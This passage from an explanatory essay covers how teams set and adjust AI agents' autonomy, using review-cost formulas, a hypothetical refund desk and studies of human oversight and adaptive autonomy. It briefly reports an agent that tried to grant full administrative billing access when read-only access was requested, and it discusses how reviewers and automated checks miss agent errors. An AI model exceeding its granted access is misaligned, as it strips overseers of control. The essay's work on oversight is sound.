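People who saw the AI's steps were much more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Their overall agreement with the AI rose only from 80% to 83%, a difference not listed as significant in the pairwise tests. The harm was therefore concentrated in cases where the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed. Perhaps three plausible steps make a wrong verdict seem better founded.

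Working through the steps before seeing the AI's answers made people more critical. When the AI accepted one false claim about a species of moth, about a quarter of these people gave the correct final answer, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who had not worked through the steps. But they were also more likely to reject good advice on some claims, so they were no more accurate overall. Rating the extracts as well made the task more mentally demanding and the results worse.

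None of the arrangements significantly affected how much people said they trusted the AI. A team that asks its reviewers whether they trust an agent may therefore learn little about whether they are accepting its mistakes.

He and colleagues collected the data in January 2024 with an AI system built partly on GPT-3.5, and people earned a bonus of only five pence for each correct answer. The figures in the last column are based on at most three claims per person. Checking facts also differs from approving actions, since someone reviewing an agent's plan may know what they want without looking anything up. Still, the result is a reason for caution about attaching an agent's own explanation to a request for approval. Anthropic takes a similar precaution by giving its automated check the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't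 lead it to allow something dangerous.

### Where a person's review is worth most

Comparing the expected loss from an error (its probability p times the loss L) with the cost of checking leaves out the chance that the checker will miss the error. If d is the chance that a reviewer notices and c is the cost of the review, then reviewing an action is worthwhile only if

d × p × L > c

At an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected loss on the £4,850 payment was £4.85. A clerk who did only as well as Anthropic's testers would prevent 66p of that loss, and one who did as badly as the testers late in a session would prevent 24p. If a clerk's time costs 50p per approval, the second clerk's check would cost more than it saved. Clerks may be better at checking payments than the testers were at checking commands, but a company should measure how well its clerks do before relying on their approvals.

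Plans give a reviewer a better chance of noticing a problem because there are fewer of them, they come before the agent has done anything, and they involve questions about what the user wants, which the user can answer best. The 39% rejection rate shows that people don't approve plans by reflex, but nobody has planted dangerous plans to see how many get approved. The fact-checking experiment suggests that a reviewer might also catch more errors by sketching a plan before reading the agent's. A plan can't cover what nobody foresaw, so a person may still need to step in later.

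Actions that an automated check blocks are more likely to be errors than ordinary requests are. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, 1,000 harmless actions will produce about four interruptions instead of 1,000 prompts, and a person has time to read four requests carefully. People can also easily correct the check's most common mistake, because they know what they meant to allow. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch, and the person who made the request could have resolved it immediately. But people who review only blocked actions will never see the dangerous actions that the check allows, which in the study of testers were 11% of the total.

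Irreversible acts justify a slow and expensive review because the possible loss is large and may be permanent. But reviewers will read carefully only if such requests are rare and look different from routine ones. A manager who approves two £30,000 settlements a year will probably read both closely. If the settlements arrive in the same queue as hundreds of ordinary invoices, with the same approval button, the manager could easily approve one without noticing what it is.

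## How to set and change an agent's independence in a team

If reviewers read carefully only when requests are few, a team has to choose which of its agent's actions to send them. Each of the three views of autonomy helps with part of that choice. Nobody has tested a method that combines them, but together they suggest this procedure:

1. Divide the work into phases, and split any phase that mixes harmless actions with harmful ones.
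2. Rate each phase for formal structure, predictability, the harm an error could do, and reversibility.
3. Set the agent's discretion over method. Fix the steps where people know them, and let the agent plan where they don't.
4. Set its freedom from approval separately. Look mainly at harm and reversibility, and count the agent's record only where past cases resemble future ones.
5. Name a person who answers for the result and has the power to change the setting.
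6. Write down what will raise or lower the setting, and whom to tell when it changes.

A team should choose an agent's method before deciding which of its actions need approval, because the agent's record with one method is poor evidence of how well it will do with another.

### A refund desk

Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week, 980 for $50 each and 20 for $5,000 each. All figures for this shop are invented. Its refund manager might rate and set the phases as follows.

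| Phase | Formal structure | Predictability | Harm from an error | Can the shop undo it? | Discretion over method | Freedom from approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order and check the refund policy | High | High | Low | Yes | Low: a model reads the message and code runs the checks | Full |
| Pay a refund of up to $100 | High | High | Up to $100 | Rarely | None: code pays the sum on the order | Full, within a daily cap |
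| Pay a larger refund | High | High | Up to $5,000 | Rarely | None | A clerk approves each one |
| Investigate an odd claim | Low | Low | Low, because the agent can only read | Yes | High: the agent plans its own search | Full |
| Write to a customer to refuse a refund | Medium | Medium | Hard to put a figure on | No | Medium: the agent chooses the words | A clerk approves each one |

How much discretion the agent gets depends mostly on how formally structured and predictable the work is, while whether it needs approval depends mostly on how harmful and reversible its actions are. Small and large payments are equally formal and predictable, but only large ones go to a clerk for approval. The investigation is the least predictable phase, but the agent can do it alone because it can't pay anyone or contact the customer during it. Even reading is harmless only if the agent sees only the customer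 data it needs.

On an ordinary day the agent would pay out about $7,000 in small refunds. A daily cap of $10,000 would leave room for busy days and limit the loss if the agent started refunding everyone who asked.

The manager is responsible for the small payments, since no clerk sees them. A clerk can fairly be held responsible for a large payment only if the clerk has time to check it and the authority to refuse it.

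### When a review is worth its cost

The $100 limit comes from the same test as for the £4,850 payment. The error rate (p) times the share of errors a reviewer catches (h) times the loss (L) must exceed the cost of a review (c):

p × h × L > c

Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a clerk catches half of the errors, and each review costs $1. Reviewing a $50 refund then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 = $0.50 on average, less than the $1 cost of the review. Reviewing a $5,000 refund saves $50 on average. Review breaks even when an error would lose $100.

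Reviewing only the 20 large refunds would gain the shop a net $980 a week, since it would save $1,000 and cost $20. Reviewing all 1,000 refunds would save $1,490 but cost $1,000, so the net gain would be half as much, $490.

The result depends heavily on how attentive the clerks are. The table shows the average saving per review if they catch 50%, 13.6% or 5% of the errors. The two lower rates come from Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and roughly 5% late in a session.

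| Loss per error | Clerk catches 50% | Clerk catches 13.6% | Clerk catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | $0.14 | $0.05 |
| $500 | $5.00 | $1.36 | $0.50 |
| $5,000 | $50.00 | $13.60 | $5.00 |
| Break-even loss | $100 | about $368 | $1,000 |

When clerks catch a smaller share of errors (a lower h), fewer reviews are worthwhile, and too many reviews may lower h further. If checking all 1,000 refunds tired the clerks until they caught only 5% of errors, the reviews would save $149 a week but cost $1,000. For the largest refunds, a better response to a low h is to improve the review. If a clerk spent $10 worth of time on each and caught 90% of the errors, the net gain per refund would rise from $49 to $80.

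A new desk won't know p, but it can calculate that a review is worth its cost when p is above c/(h × L). With h at 0.5, that threshold is 4% for a $50 refund and 0.04% for a $5,000 refund. A new agent might well get fewer than 4% of refunds wrong, but the shop shouldn't assume an error rate below 0.04% without evidence. It should therefore review large refunds from the start, and review small ones only until it has a usable estimate of p.

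How long would that take? Clerks see only the errors they catch, so what they observe is p × h. By the rule of three, n reviews without a correction put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p × h. The shop can then drop the review once 3/n × L is below c, or when

n > 3L/c

For $50 refunds, the desk would need 150 clean reviews, which it would collect in just over a day. For $5,000 refunds, it would need 15,000, which would take more than 14 years at 20 a week.

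The shop can get p × h from its records, because it is the share of reviewed refunds that clerks correct. But one correction in 1,000 could mean that the agent makes two errors and the clerks catch one, or that it makes 20 and they still catch only one. Reviewing $50 refunds is a waste of money in either case, but in the second the shop has a bad agent and doesn't know it. To find out which is true, the manager could add some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and block the payments afterwards. With 40 planted errors, the estimate of h would still have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

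The loss in the formula should include only what a later check couldn't recover. If the shop gave refunds as store credit and could usually cancel a mistaken credit the next day, approval in advance would save much less. The formula also leaves out valid refunds that clerks refuse and customers whom the agent wrongly turns away. Customers the agent turns away may never complain, so the shop could easily underestimate both p and L for refusals, which is one reason to have a clerk approve refusals even when the sum is small.

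### What should raise or lower the setting

The refund desk could change the agent's autonomy in response to four kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | At the refund desk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | The agent investigates alone but needs approval once it proposes a large payment | Some cases don't fit the phases |
| Event | A product recall suspends automatic payments for that product | Someone has to think of the event beforehand |
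| Performance | Five corrections in a sample of 100 bring back approval for every payment | The errors have already happened, and small samples are noisy |
| Workload | A long queue raises the limit for payments without approval | The agent gets more freedom just when nobody has time to watch it |

For incident response, *Adapt and Overcome* proposed changing an agent's independence when the work enters a new phase. This trigger is the easiest for colleagues to follow because they know in advance when the change will come.

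A performance trigger depends on regular checks. Suppose clerks check a random 100 small refunds each week and normally correct 1% of them. The checks cost $100 a week and prevent about $50 of losses, so the shop pays a net $50 a week to find out whether the agent has got worse. If two corrections in a week brought back full approval, chance alone would trigger the change in about 26% of weeks. With a threshold of five, false alarms would come less than once in five years, but if the agent began making five times as many errors, there would be only a 56% chance of detecting it in the first week. A team should probably choose a high threshold for ordinary errors and add a separate rule for anything serious, such as one payment to the wrong person.

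Raising the agent's autonomy requires more evidence than lowering it. If the shop started selling $200 goods, for example, clerks would need to review 600 refunds on those goods without a correction before they stopped approving each one. An agent that made errors at the old rate would pass that test only about one time in 400. A new refund policy or a new model should restart the count.

Workload is the most tempting trigger for changing the agent's independence, and probably the riskiest here. In *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out that an adaptive system can change not only who does a task but also when tasks happen, how the system communicates and what information it shows. They describe a message system for soldiers that, when its user is under heavy load, sorts incoming messages and stops pushing them at the soldier, who can look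 them up later. The refund desk could similarly hold requests that aren't urgent until a quiet hour, which would relieve the clerks without giving the agent any new authority.

Any automatic trigger can misclassify the situation. Feigh and colleagues give the example of a system that offers a pilot weather updates during an engine failure, when the pilot needs to know where to land. A refund agent might treat the start of a fraud as a busy season and process the surge of claims faster.

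### Does adaptive autonomy beat a fixed level?

A refund desk would be simpler to run if its autonomy settings never changed. *Adapt and Overcome* argued for adaptive autonomy based on what people said about imagined teammates. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* tested adaptive autonomy with people who were doing a task.

The researchers built a computer game in which a person and a robot worked through boxes of documents, books and rubbish. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch their labels, so neither could do the whole job. Either could sort books or answer the doorbell when a new box arrived, but the person sometimes missed an arrival because they couldn't see behind themselves. The team scored five points for each completed folder or shelved book and one point for each piece of rubbish.

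Fifty people, in five groups of ten, each played three eight-minute rounds. In four groups, the robot's autonomy was fixed. With no autonomy, the robot waited for commands. With low autonomy, it asked what to do next. With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for approval. With high autonomy, it acted and then told the person.

In the fifth group, the robot switched between these levels. The researchers based its rules on five considerations: how confident the robot was, what would happen if it failed, what the person seemed to be planning, whether the robot or the person was better at the task, and whether the person would have to change what they were doing. For example, the robot fetched a label if it was sure which one the person needed, and asked if it was unsure.

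| Robot's autonomy | Average team score | Average commands from the person | "Acted like a member of the team" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Low | 197 | 31 | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 203 | 19 | 4.0 |
| High | 211 | 16 | 4.3 |
| Adaptive | 220 | 17.5 | 4.1 |

The researchers concluded that teams performed best with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. Groups of ten are too small to detect anything but a large effect. Teams with the adaptive or highly autonomous robot accepted significantly more deliveries than the others. This supports letting a robot answer the door by itself, but doesn't show whether adaptive autonomy is better than fixed high autonomy. People rated the adaptive robot as the most intelligent, but its rating was significantly higher only when compared with the robot with no autonomy.

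The game also gave the robot little chance to do harm. When it brought the wrong label, people mostly worked around it, often by choosing a document to match. A refund desk can't work around a payment to the wrong customer in that way, so adapting might be worth more there than in the game. The researchers suggest trying settings with more ways to fail.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combines 35 studies of adaptive automation published since 2000. Compared with static automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations, the handling of safety and failures by 0.30, workload by 0.50 and trust by 0.40. The performance improvement means that the average person with adaptive automation did better than about 64% of people without it.

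These figures deserve less weight than those from a typical meta-analysis. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies, and the paper's 22 references include books and reviews, so readers can't check which experiments were included. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload have exactly the same width, which would be a surprising coincidence. The comparison group also mixes static automation with manual work, and adaptive automation could beat manual work without beating a well-chosen fixed level of automation.

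In Johnson's analysis, adaptive automation seemed to help most where demands on people varied a lot, while in simpler tasks a good static design did almost as well. If that is right, predictability affects not only how much autonomy to give an agent but also whether the team needs adaptive autonomy at all. The refund desk in its first phase, for example, could keep one setting for years.

Johnson also found that gains were largest when automation responded to the person's state, such as high workload, smaller when it responded to events, and smallest and least consistent when it responded to performance. But in the performance experiments, the automation typically took over when the human was doing badly, which people found annoying or stressful. At the refund desk, the clerks would be reacting to the agent's errors, so the finding is a weak argument against the five-corrections rule. It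 would be a good argument against an agent that took over from a struggling clerk.

Two broader reviews suggest why the evidence is still limited. *Adapting to the human* (Hauptman, Flathmann and McNeese, 2024) reviewed 60 of the 245 articles found in a search of a decade of human factors research. It catalogued the triggers, the types of change and the effects on people that researchers had measured, and proposed a definition of adaptive autonomy. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and found that researchers often neglected adaptability. Most studies dealt with assigning roles and coordinating work. Few dealt with how a team improves over the long term, and a short experiment such as a three-round game can't show how a clerk is affected by working beside a changing agent for a year.

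### The cost of surprising colleagues

Suppose the shop raises the agent's limit from $100 to $200 overnight. In the morning, a clerk sees a $180 refund marked as paid and assumes a colleague approved it. The clerk is relying on a check that no longer happens, even though neither the clerk nor the agent has made a mistake.

In a related problem, which automation researchers call mode confusion, a person misjudges what a system is currently doing or allowed to do. Johnson warns that people may fail to take over when automation adapts unexpectedly, because they think it will cope. Johnson advises showing people the current level of automation and the reason for any change, and letting them override it quickly.

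People can dislike even a harmless surprise. In the office game, the highly autonomous robot sometimes suggested that people do something else, and they answered only 22 of its 140 suggestions. One person, when asked to answer the door, objected that they were already on their way. Asking too often didn't work either. People responded to only 27% of the low-autonomy robot's questions, partly because they were busy and didn't see them. So if the refund agent asks a clerk something during a difficult call, the clerk's silence should not count as approval.

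Nols, Ulfert and Gevers, in *Old Theories, New Teams*, propose four conditions that govern how well a team of people and agents responds when the ways its members depend on each other shift. The conditions are predictability, observability, plannability and directability. At the refund desk, they might amount to the following:

- **Predictability:** clerks can foresee what the agent will do with a $180 refund.
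- **Observability:** they can see its current limit and what it has paid today.
- **Plannability:** they know when the limit will change and can arrange the rota around it.
- **Directability:** they can stop the agent or give it a different task.

Predictability in this list covers the agent's own behaviour as well as the work. An agent that changes its own limit every time the queue grows may fit each situation closely, but its colleagues will find it harder to predict. This is a reason to prefer a few settings that change at known points, such as the start of a shift, over a scale that changes throughout the day. Nols and colleagues present their conditions as theory with testable propositions, so we don't yet know how much each condition matters.

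### Graduated autonomy in software teams

Software teams have a form of adaptive autonomy that changes over months instead of minutes. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues call it graduated autonomy in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). The team sets the agent's level of autonomy for each class of task, records the decision with its other project documents and revises it as evidence comes in.

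They illustrate it with an invented payments team. Its agents install small updates to outside code libraries without approval, because automatic tests and a security scanner check the results. The agents also build ordinary features alone, but they must ask when the specification is ambiguous, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. Changes to the log-in code need an approved plan and a review at each step. After three months, the updates have caused no incidents, but two log-in changes have raised serious questions, so the team relaxes its rules for updates and keeps them for log-ins.

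The classes differ in how routine they are, but also in how much harm an error could do and how well automatic checks would catch one. Library updates are safe to automate largely because the tests are good. A count of cases is more informative than "three months without incident". If the agents had installed ten updates a week, those three months would give about 130 clean cases, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%.

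Díaz and colleagues also propose that the agent ask its questions in a fixed format that lists the options, the consequences of each, and the part of the specification at issue. A person answers, and the team records the answer so that no agent has to ask again. At the refund desk, an agent might ask whether a mattress counts as used once the customer has removed the wrapping. After the manager answers and adds the rule to the policy, the next such case is predictable. Over time, the unpredictable phases would shrink, and the agent could handle more cases with fixed steps and no approval.

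That seems a sensible way to expand autonomy, because the team learns something each time it says no. But Díaz and colleagues base their paper mostly on practitioners' reports and other researchers' proposals, and the benefits they describe are predictions. A rule can also become permanent because nobody remembers why the team wrote it, so each entry needs a date and an owner.

### Who sets the level

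The refund manager chose the settings in the table, but the clerks have to work under them. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. They found that the systems played three roles.

In healthcare, AI was an assistant that flagged possible problems on scans, and doctors made the decisions. In finance, it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain its decisions to customers. In management, it acted as a manager by assigning shifts or making recommendations that people had to justify rejecting. One recruiting director said the team usually went with the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason not to.

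The bank staff had the hardest position. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical problems or natural disasters. The managers judged from experience that the system had missed something in refusing these customers, but they had little chance to add the context or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker remains accountable for a decision after the authority to make it has moved to the AI.

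A refund clerk could easily end up in the same position. If the agent refuses a claim and the clerk takes the angry phone call, the clerk needs to know which rule the claim failed and what evidence would change the result. The clerk also needs to be able to make an exception, or at least reach someone who can. Requiring the clerk to sign off on each refusal isn't enough, because a clerk who must approve 200 an hour has no real chance to use that authority.

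Lee and colleagues recommend that, before introducing a system, an organisation ask where the AI sits in the chain of decisions, who will be accountable for its output, and what those workers will need as a result. Step 5 of the procedure covers who is accountable, but a manager can answer that badly by naming the most junior person available. Clerks should therefore have a say in the settings, and any of them should be able to lower the agent's freedom at once, though raising it can wait for the manager.

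The interviews are limited as evidence about agents because each role came from a single field, so some apparent effects of the role may come from working in a bank or a hospital. Some of the systems were also much simpler than current agents, because Lee and colleagues included any that used rules or algorithms to produce decisions. But the mismatch they describe doesn't depend on the technology. In 2012, Feigh and colleagues similarly noted that whoever performs a task is not always responsible for its outcome, and that splitting the two creates extra monitoring and coordination work.

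Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) divide the responsibility more widely in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*. They drew up 24 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 studies, then refined them with ten more experts. Some guidelines are for the agent and some for the person working with it. Others are for a team designer, roughly a manager, who can make the agent's role configurable, or for the organisation, which should train its staff and audit the team periodically. An outside audit would help at the refund desk, because a manager who chose the settings and is proud of the savings may be slow to notice that the settings no longer work. The experts judged whether the guidelines were clear and useful, but did not test whether teams that follow them do better.

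### Whether more autonomy makes an agent a better teammate

A manager might give an agent more autonomy, hoping that staff will accept it as a colleague. Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Is it me or is it us* with 94 people, who each experienced an agent with no, partial and high autonomy. The researchers measured how far people felt that they and the agent depended on each other, that the agent had its own role, that it was a team member and not a tool, and that they and the agent shared a team identity.

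All four measures were higher with partial autonomy than with none, but the researchers found no difference between partial and high autonomy. They describe this pattern as an inverted U, in which team feeling rises and then falls, but a rise followed by a plateau fits the result better. People's comments suggested that once an agent had partial autonomy, collaboration and human-like cues mattered more than extra independence.

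The office game supports the same conclusion. People rated how much the robot acted like a team member at 3.0 with no autonomy, 4.0 with moderate autonomy and 4.3 with high autonomy. Only the ratings for high and adaptive autonomy were significantly above the lowest.

Müller and colleagues' findings suggest that an agent which prepares a $5,000 refund and waits for a clerk's approval can already seem like a colleague, which removes one reason for the refund desk to drop approvals. However, they studied feelings, not results. If the clerks find the agent unhelpful, the manager should probably look first at how it explains cases or hands them over.

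### How the procedure compares with official guidance

Singapore has published some of the most detailed government guidance on the subject. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the country's framework for AI agents and launched it in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly. The framework recommends technical and non-technical measures and keeps people accountable for what agents do. IMDA updated it on 20 May after comments from industry. The new version includes case studies on automation bias, agents from outside suppliers and systems with several agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

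The framework starts with the same step as the procedure, in which organisations assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent. IMDA gives three examples of factors that affect the risk of an agent's actions: the scope of what it can do, how reversible those actions are, and its level of autonomy. The refund table covers the first two in its columns for harm and reversibility. Predictability isn't among the examples, though IMDA doesn't present them as a complete list. In this respect the guidance is closer to the consequences view than to *Adapt and Overcome*.

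IMDA also treats autonomy as a cause of risk, whereas in the procedure a team decides autonomy after rating the risk. Both approaches are reasonable, but together they mean that a team has to repeat the steps when it changes what the agent can do. In the refund table, investigating odd claims is rated low-harm because the agent can only read. If the manager later lets it email customers for more evidence, the claims will be as predictable as before, but the harm rating will be out of date, and the agent should not act entirely without approval until someone has rated the phase again.
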